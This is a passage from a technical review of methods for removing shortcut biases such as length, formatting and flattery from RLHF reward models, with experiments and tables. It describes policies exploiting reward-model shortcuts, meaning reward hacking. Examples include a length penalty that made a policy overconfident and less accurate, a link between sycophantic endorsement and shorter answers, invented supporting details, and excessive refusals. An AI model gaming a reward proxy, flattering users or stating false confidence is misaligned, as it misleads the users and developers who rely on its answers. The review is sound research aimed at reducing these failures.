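Alavi's main tests use images. In one, a neural network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Alavi trained it with every combination of neutralized shortcuts, using five random seeds. About 73% of the changes in group accuracy were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those had the predicted sign. When the newly neutralized shortcut had supported the right answer and another shortcut still opposed it, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, rose from 0% to 70.9% when all four shortcuts were neutralized.

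The pattern also appeared in composites of real bird photographs, where both the background and a watermark predicted the label. Neutralizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

On cat and dog images where every misleading shortcut had already been neutralized, neutralizing more shortcuts was predicted to make no difference, but it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. In these cases the network had misidentified the animal from its own features, and the remaining shortcuts had led to the right answer. Reward models probably have the same problem. Many of them, such as the WebGPT model of Singhal and colleagues, judge content poorly, so removing a helpful shortcut could expose many errors.

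The additive rule's assumptions fit preference data less well than image data. In its basic form, the rule assumes that the developer randomizes the target in every training example and never changes the content by mistake. Developers usually edit only part of a preference dataset, and their edits are imperfect. When Alavi edited only half the examples in a simulation, the neutralized shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Partial editing therefore does less damage but also removes less of the shortcut.

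Real shortcuts also tend to be correlated with one another. If the long answers in a dataset are usually the confident ones too, a reward model can give weight to both length and confidence. Once the developer neutralizes length, much of the weight on length can shift to confidence. Alavi's logistic model rules out this shift, so the rule may understate the danger.

Alavi tested no reward models. The only text experiment, on whether one sentence follows from another, compared ways of choosing edits and did not test the additive rule. Training on all 12 kinds of rewrite raised accuracy on a difficult test set from 59.0% to 64.7%, slightly more than training on a selected subset. So the rule explains how a partial fix can make a reward model misrank pairs it used to rank correctly, but it can't predict how many.

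### What a policy does with the corrected score

The additive rule applies to a fixed set of pairs, while a policy's responses change as it trains. Lamparth and colleagues work out a simple case of this. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum of those features. If the fix removes a bonus of a points per unit of length ℓ, the average of any other feature φ_j changes by:

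$$\Delta_j = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\ell, \phi_j)$$

The covariance is computed over the reference policy's responses. This is Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition applied to a correction instead of a whole reward model.

For example, suppose one extra standard deviation of length earns 0.1 points, β is 0.1, and length and confidence have a correlation of −0.3, perhaps because hedging adds words. Removing the length bonus then raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations, even though the reward model gives confidence no more reward than before. If the correlation were positive, confidence would fall. The same formula applies to true reward. If better answers tend to be longer, removing the length bonus lowers true reward unless the fix also makes the reward model score content more accurately.

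Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as a fix redirecting optimization pressure from one feature to another. That description is a bit misleading in this simple case, because the fix has no effect on a feature uncorrelated with length.

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another in best-of-N sampling. Suppose the score is the sum of length and confidence, which are independent and vary equally. The best of 16 samples is then about 1.25 standard deviations above average on each. If the score ignores length, the best of 16 is about 1.77 standard deviations above average on confidence, because the same number of samples now selects for one feature instead of two. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning when the training code divides rewards by their standard deviation. Removing one source of variation lowers the standard deviation, so the division magnifies the remaining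 variation.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also tested this in training. Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues examined. They trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The corrected score subtracted a penalty for length:

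$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

With λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens lowered the score by 4 points. The experiment had 12 runs, with four random seeds for each penalty (0, 4 and 8). Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The runs used β = 0.02 and four responses per prompt, with a limit of 256 tokens per response.

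They then tested every policy on new data. To measure factual accuracy, they asked 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had each policy give its answer and the probability that it was correct in one reply. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers against the reference answers. They also gave each policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To measure sycophancy, they pushed back on the policy's answers and counted how often it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

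| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
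| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

With λ = 8, responses became shorter, as intended. The policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. MMLU accuracy held steady, and sycophancy showed no clear trend. Because the runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on confidence and accuracy, the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning in general. With λ = 4, the same measures changed in the same direction, but only the drop in length was clear.

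Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as the off-target shortcut, and they classify the outcome as "moved, with harm". They call the policy overconfident, which is accurate but slightly misleading about the cause. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.52.

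### Could shorter answers explain the loss?

The simplest alternative explanation, that the policy no longer had room to answer properly, seems unlikely because a trivia answer and a probability take only a few words. A weaker training signal can't explain the drop in accuracy either. If the length penalty had merely drowned out the reward model's preference for good answers, accuracy should have stayed near its original 0.56, but it fell well below that.

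In a subtler version of the explanation, the penalty may have taught the policy to give the first answer that came up, without the few words of reasoning or qualification that used to precede it. Accuracy would then fall because the answers were shorter, and confidence would rise because the hedges were gone. This version is harder to dismiss because MMLU requires only a single letter and so would probably not reveal the effect.

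Refusals are another possible cause. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure them but think they are an unlikely cause, partly because the checker compared answers with reference answers. That comparison doesn't rule refusals out, because a refusal would count as a wrong answer.

A useful control would be to tell the policy trained without a penalty to answer as briefly as the penalized one. If its accuracy stayed near 0.56, brevity alone could not be the cause. Lamparth and colleagues name a second missing check, which is whether the reward model gives higher scores to the trained policy's more confident responses when length is held equal. They expect that it does, since Fein and colleagues found that this reward model penalizes hedged correct answers. Without these checks, the experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can harm a policy in ways that length and MMLU don't reveal,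 but weaker evidence that the harm came through confidence.

The policy may also have moved to shortcuts that nobody tracked. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who audited the same reward model by rewriting responses without changing their length. They found ten attributes that the reward model favored and a stronger judge disfavored, including invented supporting details. A shift toward invented details might also lower accuracy on trivia questions.

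### Does a length penalty stand for other fixes?

This penalty is fairly crude because the researchers chose its size rather than estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. The reward model had little length bias to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues found only weak within-prompt correlations between its scores and length, 0.13 on open-ended instructions and 0.02 on grade-school math problems. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by just 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit left little room for more. With λ = 8, responses ended up 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The penalty therefore created a preference for brevity rather than just canceling a preference for length.

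Other fixes may do less damage. A correction fitted to the actual bias would have been much smaller, and in the simple case above the off-target shifts shrink in proportion to the correction. Methods that change the training data or objective could also make the reward model better at recognizing correct answers, which a penalty can't do. In the additive rule, this would increase the core signal, which would outweigh the remaining shortcuts if it became large enough.

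Other length penalties have had similar trouble, though the evidence is thin. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty in PPO to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The policies still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure it against an unpenalized policy.

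For better-designed methods, the main problem is missing data. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections with best-of-N and found gains for some reward models and losses for others, but they didn't measure off-target shortcuts. None of the 30 published works they surveyed measured confidence in the optimized policy's responses.

### Length and sycophancy

A length fix can make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on whether its sycophantic answers are longer or shorter than its other answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined this by analyzing 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in each case.

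Responses that an AI judge labeled as endorsing the post author's behavior were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 109 to 140 characters). Penalizing length would therefore tend to favor endorsement.

The researchers also measured sycophancy by separately asking each model for a one-word verdict on whether the author was at fault, but this second measure gave no clear result. Responses from models that sided with the author were 15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30 shorter to 0.3 longer. The first measure is more relevant because it is based on the response whose length the researchers counted. The two measures agreed on only 72% of responses.

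The conference abstract by Lamparth and colleagues overstates the evidence by describing a link between length and sycophancy that reverses when human and AI judges disagree. In the full analysis, neither measure came from human judges, and only one showed a reliable link.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) presents a sycophancy benchmark of 420 prompts, each with one principled and one sycophantic response. The sycophantic responses were slightly longer, averaging 104 words against 96. This is weak evidence about policies, because the researchers curated the pairs by hand and the difference in length could reflect their choices.

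Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased both. For a policy like that, removing the reward model's length shortcut might also reduce sycophancy.

The GRPO experiment doesn't settle the direction either, because its sycophancy test measured whether a policy abandons a correct answer under pressure, not whether it endorses someone's behavior in a personal dispute. The direction could easily vary with the policy and the type of prompt. Before changing the reward model, a developer can estimate the direction by sampling several responses per prompt from the reference policy and checking whether the more sycophantic ones are longer or shorter.

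## Rebalancing and augmenting the preference data

Data rebalancing ranges from discarding some preference pairs to writing hundreds of thousands of new ones. Every method requires separating the shortcut from any real quality that correlates with it, and doing this incorrectly can replace one bias with its opposite.

### Filtering and matching pairs

The simplest option is to discard every pair that contains the feature, which worked for Zhang and colleagues with lists. This can't work for length, because every response has a length. Developers can instead keep equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter response won. If the longer response won 60,000 of 100,000 pairs, they would discard 20,000 of those 60,000.

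Matching overcorrects if the longer answers really were better. Discarding a third of the longer responses' wins multiplies the odds that the longer response wins by 2/3, whatever the pair's content. In a Bradley-Terry model the score gap is the log of those odds, so the longer response's score falls by log(1.5), or about 0.41 points, relative to the shorter one's. This exactly cancels the bias if labelers gave longer responses a 0.41-point bonus regardless of content, but it creates a 0.41-point penalty for length if they ignored length and the longer answers won on merit. A developer can't tell which case applies from the 60% figure alone.

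A formula from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, leads to the same conclusion. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods, but in their linear setting it is the same logistic regression as Bradley-Terry training. With small score gaps, one core feature and one shortcut on a common scale, the learned weight on the shortcut is proportional to:

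$$\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here μ_s is the average amount by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one in the shortcut feature, μ_c is the same average for the core feature, and ρ measures how strongly the two differences correlate. A reward model can give weight to a shortcut because chosen responses contain more of it or because it correlates with quality. Neither cause weakens as the number of preference pairs grows.

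Matching sets μ_s to zero, which makes the shortcut's weight negative if the shortcut is positively correlated with quality. Without matching, the weight is zero when μ_s equals ρμ_c, which happens if labelers judge only the core feature. A skew in the data therefore doesn't prove that the reward model will learn a shortcut. Excessive matching is one possible cause of the reversed length bias in newer, carefully curated reward models.

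### Adding pairs in which the shortcut loses

A developer can also keep the original pairs and add counterfactual ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first looked for skew in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which many open reward models use. When only one of the two responses had list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

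They then tested four reward models trained on that data. They made counterfactual pairs with RATE's double rewrites and asked people to judge 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was only about 15% for structure, because people also preferred the lists, even though structure had a larger skew in the training data than jargon.

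Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs by taking pairs in which neither response had the feature and using GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The chosen response remained the preferred one. They fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
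|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often the models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

The two increases are a predictable result of the design. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing response, so the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the feature everywhere. This helps with vagueness, because people dislike it, but hurts with lists, because people often like them. In the case of sycophancy, the original models already chose the flattering version less often than people did, and the new pairs made them choose it even less.

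Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built a more elaborate version for length alone. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 variants that changed a response's length but kept its content, and about 471,000 that changed the content but kept the length. A small reference reward model then compared the variants. Kim and colleagues treated a pair as length-biased if the model's preference reversed for more than half of the length variants, which happened for 47% of the pairs.

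Suppose the reference model preferred A, the longer response, to B, but preferred B once A was shortened to B's length. The new training data then pair the shortened A with B, labeling B the winner, and pair the original A with a version of equal length but worse content, labeling A the winner. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

The labels in the reversed pairs come from the reference model rather than from people, so the method assumes that this model judges content well once length is equal. The results give little support for that assumption. Kim and colleagues tested their reward models on human votes in which the preferred response was much shorter, and the augmentation raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The augmentation removed a strong preference for length, but these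 tests show little sign that the reward model learned to recognize better content.

### Pairs with no winner

A tie is a pair whose two responses are equally good but differ in the shortcut. The reward model trains on both possible labels at once, with the following loss, where Δ is the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

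The loss is lowest when the scores are equal, and its gradient with respect to the gap Δ is ½tanh(Δ/2). A pair that the model already scores equally therefore has no effect. The gradient is 0.23 at a gap of 1 and stays below 0.5 however large the gap is. A tie trains the model to ignore the shortcut, not to penalize it as a pair in which the shortcut loses would.

Moya and colleagues show that in their linear model, ties shrink the weight on the shortcut without reducing the weight on core features, because the two responses in a tie don't differ in those features. If the shortcut is uncorrelated with quality and varies as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, their equations imply that one tie per ordinary pair halves the shortcut's weight and nine reduce it by 90%. Ties with twice as large a difference in the shortcut count four times as much, so a developer can use fewer ties by making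 that difference extreme.

Another way to use less data is to choose the ties on which the model is most wrong. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) rank ties by the size of the score gap an already trained model gives them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, also predicted it during training. In the test, those fields pointed to the worse hotel. Accuracy was 92.1% with the 500 highest-ranked ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, the safe response usually had more of a certain emoji during training but fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with the highest-ranked ties and 59.3% with random ones.

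Both tasks are artificial, and the researchers knew the shortcuts and could edit them exactly. With real text, somebody has to decide that two responses are equally good. Commenters on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier paper, discussed the case where developers can judge only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. Ties can then reduce the reward for answers that look good only at a glance, but they can't correct errors that careful inspection misses.

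### RRM: responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid both editing and judging equality by reusing responses to other prompts. For each preference pair, they draw two other pairs from the dataset at random. This gives one prompt and six responses, of which two were written for that prompt. They label any two of these responses as follows:

- If both were written for the prompt, the original label stands.
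- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties. Suppose chosen responses in the dataset often contain bold type. A response with bold type that won on its own prompt now loses on other prompts, often to one without bold type that at least addresses the question. Bold type becomes about equally common among winners and losers. The same happens with length or a stock opening phrase, so the developer doesn't need to know which features are shortcuts.

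Most of the new pairs are very easy because an off-topic response is usually obvious, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. This expanded their dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs and in close to half of the expanded set.

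The RRM paper trained two ranking models from Gemma-2-9b-it, one on the original preference data and one on the augmented data. A ranking model sees two responses together and predicts the winner instead of scoring each one. Augmentation raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) but fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%). The paper also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses. In best-of-N sampling, the model trained without augmentation selected responses with this opening more often than the model trained with it.

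The method can only remove features that are recognizable without the prompt, so it cannot remove sycophancy. An answer that agrees with the user's false belief is on topic, so it wins all its comparisons with borrowed responses. A rejected answer with a factual error wins them too. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable answers, which is doubtful for safety data because a response may have been rejected for being harmful. Safety accuracy still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, so this problem did not outweigh the benefits in their experiment.

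### Crome: pairs that should and should not change the score

Balancing a shortcut doesn't by itself make a reward model better at recognizing quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that aims to do both. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities while keeping the rest the same. The better answer in each pair is labeled as preferred, which teaches the reward model what should change its score.

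The rewrites also change other things. A clearer answer may be longer, for example, so the reward model could learn length from these pairs too. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Clarity no longer matters because neither answer is relevant, so any score gap must come from something else. Crome does the same with the original pairs. The final loss combines the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for pairs that have a winner and the tie loss for the others.

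Srivastava and colleagues compared three Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. It was more accurate than RRM on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model keeps its ranking after changes such as paraphrasing or added punctuation. In the ranking-model version, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 of these changes. Every version of Crome trained with ties did better than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

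Some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the model that writes the pairs. The ranking version of Crome scored 5.3 points higher than RRM on RewardBench when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the pairs, and 2.6 points higher when Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model, wrote them. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a particular model to write the pairs, but the smaller advantage with Gemma also suggests that the reward model learned facts or safety judgments from Gemini as well as learning to ignore style.

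### How many bad edits the data can tolerate

Methods that rewrite answers sometimes change the content by mistake but keep the old label. Alavi calculates how many such errors training can tolerate under the additive rule. Let p be the probability that the core signal agrees with the label in correctly edited data, and let δ be the share of edits that reverse that signal. Agreement then falls to p − δ(2p − 1).

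Let R be the combined strength of the shortcuts that the edits don't cover, which is the sum of their log-odds. The classifier gets every group right only if the core signal outweighs R, so its agreement with the label must exceed σ(R). Solving for δ gives the limit:

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

With p = 0.95, the limit depends on the uncovered shortcuts as follows:

| Uncovered shortcuts, with agreement with the label | σ(R) | Tolerated share of bad edits |
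|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| One at 0.6 | 0.60 | 39% |
| One at 0.8 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Two at 0.8 | 0.94 | 1% |
| Two at 0.85 | 0.97 | None |

A developer who edits only for length might therefore tolerate many mistakes if length is the main shortcut, but almost none if flattery and confidence also strongly predict the labels. In the last row, at least one group fails even with perfect edits.

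In simulations, the limit was within 0.01 of the formula's value. The risk is greater if the training data contain no noise and the model fits them perfectly. In one such simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Regularization, which discourages large weights, restored some tolerance for bad edits. Alavi derived the limit for linear classifiers, so the percentages are only illustrative for reward models.

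The designs differ in how vulnerable they are to this problem. In the pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the edited response is supposed to lose, so accidental damage to its content doesn't make the label wrong. When a pair is labeled a tie, damage to either response makes the label wrong, and the reward model learns to ignore a real difference in quality. Kim and colleagues filtered their edits with a classifier that checked whether the content had changed as intended. It rejected about 1% or less of them, which could mean that the edits were very accurate or that the classifier missed errors. A developer would have to read a random sample of the accepted edits to find out which. RRM avoids the problem because it doesn't edit responses, and this may be its main practical advantage.

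### Reweighting pairs during training

Developers can also keep the existing pairs and reweight them. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to pairs whose outcome depends on surface features. Before training, it uses simple rules to write versions of each chosen response that keep the content but neutralize formatting, wordiness or stock phrases. During training, it replaces the chosen response with these versions and measures how the current reward model's scores change.

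A pair's sensitivity s is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty for each version that scores below the rejected response. The pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is then:

$$w = \max(w_{\min},\, 1 - \gamma s)$$

They set γ to 1 and w_min to 0.1. If neutralizing the surface changes the gap by 0.3 and the chosen response still wins, the pair's weight is 0.7. If the gap changes by 0.9 or more, the weight is 0.1, so no pair is dropped.

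The penalty may sometimes work against the method. It applies whenever the neutralized response loses, even if the original also lost. A pair in which the model scores a plain correct answer below a richly formatted wrong one would therefore lose weight, even though such pairs are the ones that correct a formatting shortcut.

Wang and colleagues use a different method, patterning, which calculates a weight for each training pair using a fully trained reward model. They sample many slightly altered versions of the model's parameters and record each version's loss on every pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. If the loss on a pair rises and falls with the loss on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They specify the changes they want on each split, solve for the weights that should produce them, and train a new reward model with those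 weights.

The table compares the two methods on RM-Bench, where style favors the correct answer on the Easy split and the wrong one on the Hard split.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
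| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning with 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29.4 |

Patterning with three targets raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0 points, leaving overall accuracy about the same (66.9% before, 66.4% after). Part of the loss on Easy was intentional, because Wang and colleagues' target called for worse results there. The loss also isn't necessarily damage, because style had helped the original model do better on Easy pairs than on Normal ones. If the style bonus disappeared and nothing else changed, all three accuracies would move to the Normal level of about 70%.

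The training seems to have partly removed the style preference without improving the model's judgment of content. Easy accuracy is still higher than Hard accuracy, so the preference did not reverse on average, and Normal accuracy did not improve. However, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that the model should answer, and the researchers traced this to a small class of training pairs. Their version with 15 targets, one for each difficulty level in each of five categories, reduced this problem and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. But it lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points, while the simpler version lowered it by 1.4. RM-Bench supplied the targets, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent test, and its results suggest that part of the gain was specific to RM-Bench.

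DynaCF, by contrast, left most of the style preference in place, with a gap of 41 points between Easy and Hard accuracy, but Normal accuracy rose by 3.8 points and Easy accuracy hardly changed. The reward model apparently got better at judging content. The gains were smaller on the larger Qwen3-8B, where Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%.

DynaCF's results depend on when its weights are calculated. When Liu and colleagues calculated them once, before training, Hard accuracy was 38.5% and overall accuracy 66.4%, compared with 41.3% and 69.0% for ordinary training. Calculating them once after a short warm-up also did worse than ordinary training, but results improved steadily as the weights were recalculated more often. Their explanation is that a new reward model hasn't yet learned which shortcuts to use, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will cause trouble.

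Fixed weights aren't always harmful, though. Patterning also fixes its weights before the second training run, but calculates them from a model that has already learned the shortcuts. The weights calculated on Gemma 2 9B also reduced the bias of the 2B and 27B versions, and partly worked for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests the weights reflect something about the data as well as the model used to calculate them.

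### Curation on a large scale

A developer with enough resources can try to improve all the labels instead of targeting particular shortcuts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained their reward models on a curated 26 million.

Human annotators first checked a small set of labels under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have code run before judging it. Language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar examples with human labels. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model and tested it on the human labels. For every pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labeling, and fewer for pairs it got right confidently. This stage produced about 1 million pairs. The researchers then filtered the remaining tens of millions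 of pairs without further human work, using the best reward model and a second one trained only on human-verified data.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.7% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 74.4%. All the new models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When Liu and colleagues compared several existing reward models based on Gemma-2-27B, the versions with modified losses had lower average scores than the original. They caution that this comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that better labels can matter more than a better loss.

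They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. This weakens the evidence for RRM and Crome, whose main reward-model gains are on RewardBench, with scores between 79% and 88%.

The automatic stage could preserve shortcuts because it keeps a pair without relabeling it when the best reward model assigns high confidence to the existing label. The model and the original labeler may agree because both favored the longer or more flattering answer. Fein and colleagues found that these models penalize verbosity, which shows that curation can also overcorrect.

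### What happened to the policies

Bharadwaj and colleagues, DynaCF and patterning report only reward-model results, so they can't show whether a policy would switch to another shortcut. The two tie-training papers fine-tuned policies directly on preference pairs, but *Selective Tie Learning* measured how well its policies chose between two given options, not what they wrote. The most detailed results for policies optimized against a repaired reward model come from RRM and from Kim and colleagues.

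Liu and colleagues trained their policy with DPO. They sampled five responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and paired the response the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Kim and colleagues used PPO with a 3-billion-parameter policy. Both tested their policies on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges each answer against a reference model's answer. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if the two answers were equally long.

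| Study and reward model | Optimization | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM study, ordinary | Best-of-8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM study, augmented | Best-of-8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| RRM study, ordinary | Best-of-64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM study, augmented | Best-of-64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| RRM study, ordinary | DPO | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
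| RRM study, augmented | DPO | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| Kim and colleagues, ordinary | PPO | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Kim and colleagues, augmented | PPO | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The studies used different opponents (GPT-4 for RRM and Llama-2-7B-chat for Kim and colleagues), so win rates can only be compared within a study. In every comparison, the policy wrote much shorter answers and won slightly more often. Length-controlled win rates rose by 11 to 22 points, while ordinary win rates rose by only 2 to 5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving answers that are about as good in fewer words. That is still a benefit, and for RRM it grew as optimization increased from best-of-8 to best-of-64.

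Most of this benefit came from the pairs in which an off-topic response loses, and RRM's ties contributed little. Without the ties, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found RRM's augmentation effective, and found that adding responses designed to fool the reward model improved the policies trained against it.

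The evidence on how Crome affects a policy's responses comes only from best-of-N selection. Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses that Crome and RRM selected from the same model. With 32 samples per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, with ties in the rest. With four samples, the figures were 28% and 14%.

True reward probably rose in these experiments, but the main results measure length and win rates, not confidence or flattery, so they can't show whether removing a shortcut had side effects. Another limitation is that the judges were language models. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favors lists and bold type, so a policy that replaced length with formatting could look better than it was.

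The answer lengths in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggest that their correction went too far. Their policy's answers averaged 2,061 characters before PPO, and training with the augmented reward model cut this almost in half. Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition, a score unrelated to length should have left the average roughly unchanged. The reward model therefore probably gave higher scores to the policy's shorter responses, even though it looked almost neutral on length in the human votes. Brevity alone doesn't explain the higher win rate. Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model. Its answers were about as short, at 1,026 characters, but it won only 11% of comparisons.

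## Training the reward model to be invariant to a shortcut

Invariance training usually keeps the preference pairs and adds a term to the loss that penalizes the reward model for relying on a shortcut, whereas rebalancing changes the pairs and keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Researchers use "invariant" for at least three properties, and a reward model can have one without the others.

### Three meanings of invariance

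The property developers usually want is counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define it for a feature Z, such as length, by this condition:

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Here T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the feature had value z. For example, padding an answer should not change its score. Training for this invariance directly requires counterfactual pairs, which Wang and colleagues consider too hard to make for a feature like length.

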